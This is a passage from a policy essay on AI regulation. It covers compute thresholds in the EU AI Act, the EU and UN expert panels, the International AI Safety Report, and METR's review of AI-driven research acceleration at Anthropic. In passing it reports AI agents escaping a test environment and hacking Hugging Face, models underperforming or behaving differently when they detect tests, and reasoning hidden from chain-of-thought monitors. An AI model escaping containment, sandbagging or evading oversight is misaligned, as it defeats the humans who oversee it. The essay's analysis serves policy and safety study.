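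Along with the notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. It might show, for instance, that an inefficient training run produced a mediocre model. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and maintain strong cybersecurity.

Below the line, the Commission has to make the case. It can designate a model using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

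- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, which can include biological sequences
- results on tests of ability, including how far the model can work alone
- reach among businesses, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

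After six months the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it needs new reasons.

The threshold therefore mainly determines who has the burden of proof, so an error in it matters less than under SB 53. The Commission can also change the threshold for everyone without new legislation, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

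### Who sits on the panel and what it can do

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, almost a year after advertising for members. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country has at least one member and no country has more than three, and at least 80% of the experts come from the EU and associated countries such as Norway. The members include Yoshua Bengio, who supported California's vetoed bill, and Markus Anderljung, whose 2023 paper used 10^26 as an example.

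Members may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers or take instructions from anyone, and each publishes a declaration of interests. Most work in academia. The rules can't remove every tie, because much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working with their developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, a testing organisation that has published joint work with OpenAI. A panel without anyone in that position would know much less about testing in practice, so public declarations are probably a better safeguard than a stricter ban.

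The panel has no direct right to a developer's files. If a third of its members (20 of the 60) agree, it can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can refuse. Members who see confidential data must keep it secret, so they may know more than they can tell a legislator.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, which needs a simple majority. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must state the facts and reasons behind it and name a contact at the developer. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model or designate it as having systemic risk, but it doesn't have to do any of these.

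An alert on the second ground is close to what Pielke calls a science arbiter's answer, since the panel reports whether a model meets conditions that legislators have already written. The panel must still judge which effects count as significant, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But 60 experts can agree that a particular model is dangerous without agreeing on AI policy. The drawback is that alerts concern particular models, so members who think the line itself is in the wrong place can only advise the Commission to move it.

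### The Joint Research Centre's alternatives

The Commission also has its own science service, the Joint Research Centre. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Centre brought together outside experts to work out how to identify general-purpose models and decide which of them might pose systemic risk (Joint Research Centre, 2025). The experts produced six studies, and MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists among their subjects the use of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and the use of a model's reach as a criterion. Both could supplement the compute line, though neither is available before training.

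In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed that a developer notify the regulator when it commits resources to the main training run, which would give officials months to prepare. At that stage the developer can only forecast the run's compute, so they also wanted clearer guidance on how certain the developer must be that the run will cross the line. They worked with Lennart Heim, who had earlier defended compute as a first filter, and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI.

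Checking a developer's number is harder, particularly if the developer has not declared the run. The study, part of the centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses three methods: comparing different ways of measuring the same run, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large computing clusters. Monitoring would catch an undeclared run only if the cluster was under observation, and many clusters are outside Europe.

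Erben and colleagues proposed regular dates for reviewing the threshold, with regulators and expert groups assessing it continuously. The Joint Research Centre published the study with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The study gave the Commission several options and a procedure for choosing among them, much as an honest broker would, and the Commission remained free not to act.

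### The position in December 2026

Nobody outside the Commission has a firm count of the models covered. Early ones included OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by LexisNexis. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* reports an Epoch AI count of more than 30 models in May 2026, but the same site had given 12 a month earlier, so the figure is shaky. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) predicted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the line in the coming months. These estimates cover models that exceed the line, whether or not their developers have notified the Commission or lost a rebuttal.

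The threshold is still 10^25. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 on changing it, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 made the review a priority for the year but ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. That order is questionable, since a higher threshold would make those criteria matter more. By April the Commission had not committed to an update, and it had not made one by early December.

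There is also no public sign of a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work without mentioning one. After a special meeting on 9 October about AI systems escaping their developers' control, the panel did supply questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed.

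The companies have more reason to answer than they would have had a year earlier. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher figure applies, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million.

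The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One group covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of released models, and the other covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including Chinese ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She also admitted that the models are getting harder to evaluate. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself.

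### Whether experts can reopen the number quickly enough

Defenders of the design can argue that the exact number matters less than it does in California, because the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the line without changing the law. The EU's line is also lower. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold, but many of them probably exceed 10^25. If the line eventually covers too many models, developers of harmless ones can rebut the presumption. Changing the line rarely can also help companies, which plan large training runs well in advance and need to know which rules will apply. The AI Office also used its new powers within a month.

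Critics can also point to the past year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission had intended to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, when the duties began, until August 2026, when the Commission's full powers began. It appointed the panel ten months into that period. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the count of 30 or more models is right, that is roughly one person per model, before counting any work on models below the line. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing technology.

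In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could enforce anything, however much compute the models had used. A faster procedure for changing the threshold would not have helped. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that raised another problem. The strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including their compute, and the signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

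The critics have the better case on how the system works in practice, but not on its legal design. Three months for objections to a delegated act is short for legislation, and an alert could come sooner. Hiring people, getting evidence and persuading the Commission to decide are the slow parts. Legislators who copy this model could require the regulator to answer each alert publicly by a fixed date, and let the panel formally propose a new threshold. They would also need to give the panel some information about models below the line, because their developers have no duty to notify anyone and an expert can't raise an alert about a model whose abilities nobody outside the company has seen.

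## International panels that may not recommend policy

The EU's scientific panel can ask a regulator to examine a particular model, but two larger international groups that advise governments on frontier AI cannot. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is a panel of 40 experts at the United Nations. Both follow the climate panel's rule of informing policy without prescribing it, and both have so far told legislators less about thresholds than that rule allows.

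### The report that began at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, the governments at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, commissioned a shared scientific assessment of the most capable AI systems. Yoshua Bengio chairs the assessment. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn. The second, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The second full edition came out in February 2026.

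According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), its team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the text. Companies, campaign groups and senior researchers commented on drafts, as did an advisory panel whose members came from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The countries include China but not the United States, where developers built nearly two-thirds of the notable models of 2024. The reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which could comment on descriptions of their own practices but not veto them.

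The report words disagreement in a few standard ways. On jobs, it says some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly. It says AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate sharply. It usually attributes policy ideas to others, in phrases such as "some experts argue", and it lists "challenges for policymakers" instead of recommendations. It often doesn't say how many experts hold each view or what evidence would change their minds.

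The edition's central idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks builds up slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The edition describes both dangers without saying which is worse.

They also give good reasons to be careful with capability thresholds, because test results often fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed similar. In other experiments, models have underperformed during tests. A law that imposes duties above a certain score would need some protection against misleading results.

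In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks that say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous, mostly as if-then policies. A legislator considering a pause can find several private versions of one among them. These are some of the promises as they stood in late 2025:

| Developer | Trigger | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
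| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" risk level | Stop development |
| Magic | A model passes set scores on capability tests | Test for dangerous abilities and add protections, or halt development |
| Amazon | A model could cause significant public harm if misused | Withhold public release until safeguards are in place |

The triggers are hard to compare, since each company words them differently and few put a number on the risk they will accept. Outsiders have done little to check whether the companies keep these promises. The promises have had some effect, since several developers tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

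In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls capability thresholds and if-then commitments "practical approaches" to reducing serious failures, but the chapter on risk management says evidence of real-world effectiveness is limited. Politicians can evidently read a neutral list of measures as an endorsement of them, much as governments did with carbon removal in the climate scenarios.

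### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. Its job is to document what scientists agree and disagree about, in regular reports and shorter thematic briefs. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel can't help a legislator whose main worry is autonomous weapons.

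The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it probably also keeps out some of the newest evidence, which few scientists have had time to examine.

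The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers topics from farming to child safety, and it sometimes makes recommendations despite the rule against prescribing policy. It says that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It objects that a total ban on generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health care. It also calls moving from policing content to regulating the design of persuasive systems the most urgent shift governments need to make. The panel is more cautious about frontier models, perhaps because its members agree less about them.

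The first thematic brief, published on 21 September, covered the summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence of safety.

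UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the brief the same day and noted a call for states to explore an institution that could bring them together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would need to know which capabilities to watch and at what level to act, but the preliminary report does not propose any levels.

### Two passages on thresholds

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues note that some laws use training compute thresholds to decide which models need risk management. Like California's working group, they add that these thresholds may now work less well because they leave out the compute a model uses while answering.

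That is correct and useful, but a California legislator reconsidering the 10^26 threshold would not learn from it whether to lower the number, count the extra compute or add a capability test, nor which models each change would cover.

The rule against recommending policy only partly explains this omission, because estimating how many leading models fall below 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would not have broken the rule.

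The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds the developers set themselves, but without standard tests or outside verification. This suggests that a law should give someone outside the company the job of checking, but it doesn't help a legislator decide where to put the threshold.

A bullet point later in the same report may matter more. In it, the panel says that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, not only the model. If that is right, a compute threshold can at best be a first filter, and even a capability test of the model alone may miss a danger. The panel does not spell out these consequences for threshold design, and a legislator could easily overlook them.

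The two groups also define loss of control differently. The Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control. The UN brief defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents arguably met the UN brief's definition for a while but not the Safety Report's, because people did stop them. If a bill required a pause after a loss of control, the definition it used could determine whether last summer's incident would have qualified. Either group could point this out without recommending a pause.

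### Bengio's several roles

Besides leading both assessments, Bengio sits on the EU's scientific panel. He also supported California's SB 1047, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Pielke's terms, he is an arbiter or broker in some of these roles and an issue advocate in others.

Bengio advocates openly, which avoids the worst of what Pielke warns about. The Safety Report states that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views, and its senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is much more sceptical than Bengio about catastrophic risks. But the same disclaimer gives Bengio ultimate responsibility for the text. An opponent of a pause can cite the 2023 letter as a reason to discount the report without reading it.

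Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, and lose their authority if they fail to balance the two. By that standard, a chair who campaigns is a liability even if the report is accurate. But a rule against campaigning would leave more of the public argument to companies with a financial interest in the outcome.

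Bengio seems aware of the distinction. In September he told reporters that people should separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Joelle Barral, another panel member, said at the same event that investing in fear was not very helpful. She may be right, but she is an executive at Google DeepMind, so her outside position is relevant, as Bengio's is.

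Legislators may also mistake overlapping panels for independent ones. The UN panel cites the Safety Report when it describes the evidence dilemma. Two of the panel's members besides Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who were lead writers on the California report, also helped write the Safety Report. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent.

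### How much evidence is enough

Other researchers have been more direct about what to do when evidence is scarce. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Governments could, for example, encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

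Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They also list 15 regulatory goals that would help produce evidence.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Under both, governments would make developers disclose more, and Stephen Casper and Bommasani both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report. The harder question is what a legislator may do before the information arrives. If a bill would pause training above some level of capability, its opponents might ask for proof that such models are dangerous. Casper and colleagues' argument suggests asking who could have produced that proof. If only the developers could, a high standard of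 proof rewards them for not looking for dangers or not disclosing what they find.

The tobacco comparison is limited because cigarette companies had strong evidence of harm and hid it, whereas AI developers are often uncertain themselves. The California report counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened, so Bommasani's side does not insist on waiting for a disaster.

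Even a duty to report can delay further measures, because a legislature can pass it, call it a first step and then do nothing more. To guard against that, the law could set a date for a vote on further measures or specify a reported result that would trigger them.

A panel could also sort policies by how far a government can undo their mistakes, without recommending any of them. A legislature can repeal a useless reporting duty, but it can't reverse the open release of a model. A long pause is partly reversible, since developers can resume training but patients can't get back the years they waited for a medicine. Sorting policies this way would make the evidence dilemma easier to act on.

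*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, take on part of this work. According to the paper, several institutions produce evidence and a few have begun to summarise it, but none exists to form a consensus among AI researchers. It recommends that the conference start with pilot projects based on lessons from the climate panel. It rejects the objections that researchers disagree too much and that policy is not the conference's business.

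The paper understates the first objection, at least for compute thresholds, on which it describes three camps. A text that all three could sign would probably be too vague to help anyone draft a bill. A survey showing how many researchers hold each view, and why, would be more useful. But many people at NeurIPS work for the developers, and most of the others can't see the developers' internal data, so even a large majority might not be well informed about the newest models.

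### Can yearly reports keep up?

The 2026 Safety Report drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it was already two months behind when it appeared. The UN panel's preliminary report was also soon out of date. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for the public on 9 July, eight days after the panel's report was released. The company had first limited the model to trusted partners because the American government wanted time to assess it. Officials had earlier intervened in the same way with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Governments were thus already deciding, one model at a time, which to hold back while the panel's first full report was still at least six months away.

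A rough calculation shows how much a reader can miss. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the length grows over *t* months by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

If the next Safety Report appears in February 2027, a legislator who consults the current edition just before then will be relying on evidence about 14 months old. Over that time, the tasks that agents can complete will have become 2^(14/7) = 4 times as long if their length doubles every seven months, or 2^(14/4) ≈ 11 times as long if it doubles every four. According to the current edition, agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, so the true figure by then would be between two and nearly six hours. An update based on evidence seven months old would reduce the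 error to a factor of between 2 and 3.4. The calculation assumes a steady trend and covers only software, but many of the worries about cyberattacks and automated AI research concern software work.

Statements about risk can become outdated, just as numbers can. The 2026 edition said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of losing control. That may have remained true through the summer under the report's strict definition, but a reader in August, after the Hugging Face breach, would have underestimated the problem's urgency. The UN published its brief on the breach about two months after the incident ended, so thematic briefs can correct a yearly report fairly quickly if the panel chooses the right topics.

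Other findings last longer. For example, developers still know more about their models than governments do, as they did in January 2025. A yearly report can therefore help a legislator decide what a threshold should measure, but it is a poor source for the threshold's numerical value.

Either group could publish a short monthly table showing which released models exceed each threshold already in law and which of the strongest models do not. The table would not require agreement on policy or break the rule against recommending it. The difficulty would be getting the compute figures from developers.

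## METR's investigation of Anthropic and the developers' hold on information

A table of which models exceed which thresholds would need figures that only developers have. METR staff got an unusually close look at such figures from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when they examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### The question and the access

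METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that dangerous abilities could emerge suddenly if AI systems greatly speed up the development of further AI. METR therefore asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change came from AI doing research, and whether anything was likely to stop the acceleration.

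Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, past data on the efficiency of its training methods, compute figures, staff surveys, counts of code and records of spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met METR often and did some of the analysis. Their help was probably essential, but it means METR relied partly on the company's own experts to interpret its data.

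### Twice the earlier pace

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that merges many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

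Based on all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. That range matters a great deal to a legislature setting a capability threshold, because a threshold that models would have reached in three years at the old pace would be reached in about 28 months at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice the pace, and 12 months at three times the pace.

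METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so legislators relying on a compute threshold would have had no sign of it. METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI instead of doubling. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

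In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity gains may not translate into equal gains for the whole company. METR (2026) had explained in May that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately, though surveys are cheap and can cover subjects that are otherwise hard to study.

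METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, or because METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI. It may instead have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes lagged behind real-world effects. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it got more data.

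### What Anthropic removed

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles and the detailed description of the data. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some of the removals were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

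Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted by Boston 25 News. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a road map" for going faster. The worry is reasonable, because rivals who learned which methods were working might speed up too, adding to the danger METR was investigating. But the same reason could justify hiding almost anything important about a successful research programme. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what people learned about its progress. It is hard to say whether that interest favoured disclosure or secrecy, since fast progress attracts investors and may also attract regulators.

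METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the evidence Anthropic kept hidden can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR both to report the evidence correctly and to weigh it sensibly, and they cannot see what a different group of experts would have made of it.

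Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can reanalyse the Anthropic investigation as statisticians reanalysed METR's best-known earlier work. That work used 228 tasks to estimate the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, and METR released data with the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses the data to reproduce METR's chart, criticise its method and fit new models.

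Outsiders therefore cannot settle whether Anthropic has reached one of its own limits. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish promised a separate report on where the company stands. If a law used a similar trigger, the developer and its evaluator could disagree about whether it had been met, and legislators would have no evidence for deciding between them.

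### METR's money and its ties to developers

METR is funded by donations. It received about $17 million through a group of philanthropists in 2024, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Its supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, according to its website.

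The companies give METR free use of their models but no money, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on earlier assessments. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, which regulates the same companies. Depending on developers for free model use is probably a smaller problem than depending on them for internal data, because METR could raise money to pay for the models but could not get the data elsewhere if a developer stopped giving it access.

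METR does not appear lenient toward Anthropic in its published reviews. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, partly because it drew on a poorly designed staff survey. On the day it published the acceleration findings, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had said in that report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR, which had also read a private version, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", so even a committee aide who had read the public version carefully would have been misinformed.

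### Measures the developers proposed

During METR's investigation, developers began to suggest their own measures of how fast AI was advancing. Anthropic published three in September, after its chief executive had called for slower progress. In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limiting pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. Kaplan objected to this proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and suggested a different set of measures.

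| Measure | Published values | Main weakness | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI (Anthropic, September) | Claude leads 26% of the work and takes part in over 90% | A share of work does not show how much faster research goes | Only with internal records |
| Monitoring of AI agents (Anthropic, September) | Monitors blocked about 1 in 47,000 decisions | A low rate may mean good behaviour or poor monitoring | Yes, if the company lets testers attack the monitors |
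| Division of compute (Anthropic, September) | 6% of research compute went to safety in one week of July | The company decides what counts as safety | Only with internal records |
| Pretraining loss (OpenAI, November) | About 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.902 for o3, 0.876 for GPT-4.5 | Misses ability gained later in training | Only with access to the model at an early stage |
| Capability index (Anthropic, December) | 127 for GPT-4o, 149 for o3, 137 for GPT-4.5 | Tests wear out and favour tasks that are easy to check | Yes, for released models |

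The first measure comes closest to what worries people about automated AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. But AI may be taking over the easiest work first, in which case the next quarter of the work will take longer. Whether Claude "led" a project is also a matter of judgement, and Anthropic makes that judgement about itself.

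For the second, Anthropic studied more than 30,000 agents running simultaneously, which made over a billion decisions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). At one block per 47,000 decisions, a billion decisions would produce about 21,000 blocks. A second monitor, which works after the event, flagged one or two records per thousand for a closer look. Legislators can't tell from either rate how much the monitors missed. They probably missed some, because in March a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

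The safety share is the easiest of the three to misread. Anthropic points out that safety research often needs less compute than training a large model, so 6% of the compute could be a larger share of the effort. A single week may also not be typical.

Perplexity needs a little more explanation. A language model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is then

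e^loss (if the loss uses natural logarithms and is averaged per token).

If a model always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. To compare two developers' models fairly, a regulator would need to run both on the same text, ideally text that neither had seen in training, and adjust for differences in how they split it into tokens.

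OpenAI has a serious argument for limiting pretraining, which is that a limit might keep models easier to supervise even if it did not hold back every other ability. Companies monitor models partly by reading the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor cannot read it.

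Pretraining loss works badly as a general limit on capability. IT之家 reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. The gains came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that developers could manipulate the loss figure once a limit depended on it, and that they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. Kaplan works for a competitor and used Anthropic's own index, so the comparison calls for some caution. Still, another index would have to give vastly different results for pretraining loss to be a good measure of overall ability.

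Kaplan would combine capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and resident outside auditors. Developers would also wait before using a new model internally to build the next one.

The capability scores have faults too. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The later score is close to the practical ceiling, which is about 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. An index can replace such tests with harder ones, but somebody has to choose them, and each replacement would change the meaning of a threshold written into law.

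METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) from tests of ability. Kaplan reports that misalignment scores for Anthropic's models improve with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2, but admits that the models' greater awareness of testing makes the trend hard to interpret.

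### What advisers get wrong from outside

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, many of them far below, and wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Before December, an adviser who relied on those estimates could have told a committee in good faith that the 10^26 threshold in three states' laws covered Anthropic's newest models. The adviser would have been wrong, and would have had no company figure to check the estimates against.

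Outside estimates of how much AI speeds up research also varied. In *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside observer guessed that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The observer's overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the relevant labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms (compute for experiments is another), and better algorithms account for only part of progress.

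A July note from METR (2026), by Thomas Kwa, started from a published figure instead. Anthropic had said that its staff were producing eight times as much code per day. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, a researcher's overall productivity rises by a factor of

8^*β*,

where *β* is the share of the work that was coding before AI. If coding was a third of the job, the factor is 8^(1/3) = 2, and if it was half, the factor is 8^(1/2) ≈ 2.8. Kwa concluded that individual researchers were plausibly more than twice as productive. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain, and faster researchers do not speed up the company by the same amount if they have to wait for compute.

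*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had also reported a survey in which its researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was worth a fourfold speed-up of all their work. A legislator could therefore have heard from informed people that the speed-up from AI was 1.2, 2 or 4 times, though these people were measuring different things and mostly guessing at the inputs.

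Public data can still show the general direction of AI progress. Epoch AI tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering. The analysis did not require any developer's permission, but it could not show what AI contributed inside a company or how capable the unreleased models were.

By contrast, an adviser who has seen internal data may be unable to share it. METR can tell a committee that the rate of progress has roughly doubled, but it cannot show opposing experts much of the evidence for that judgement. Recommending a single threshold is therefore risky, since legislators would have to take the number on trust. The adviser could instead offer options for different rates of progress, such as how often to review a threshold if the true speed-up is 1.3, 2 or 3 times. Members should also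 ask whether the advice would change without the hidden evidence. If it would not, the redactions matter much less than they seem to.

### Ways to share the evidence

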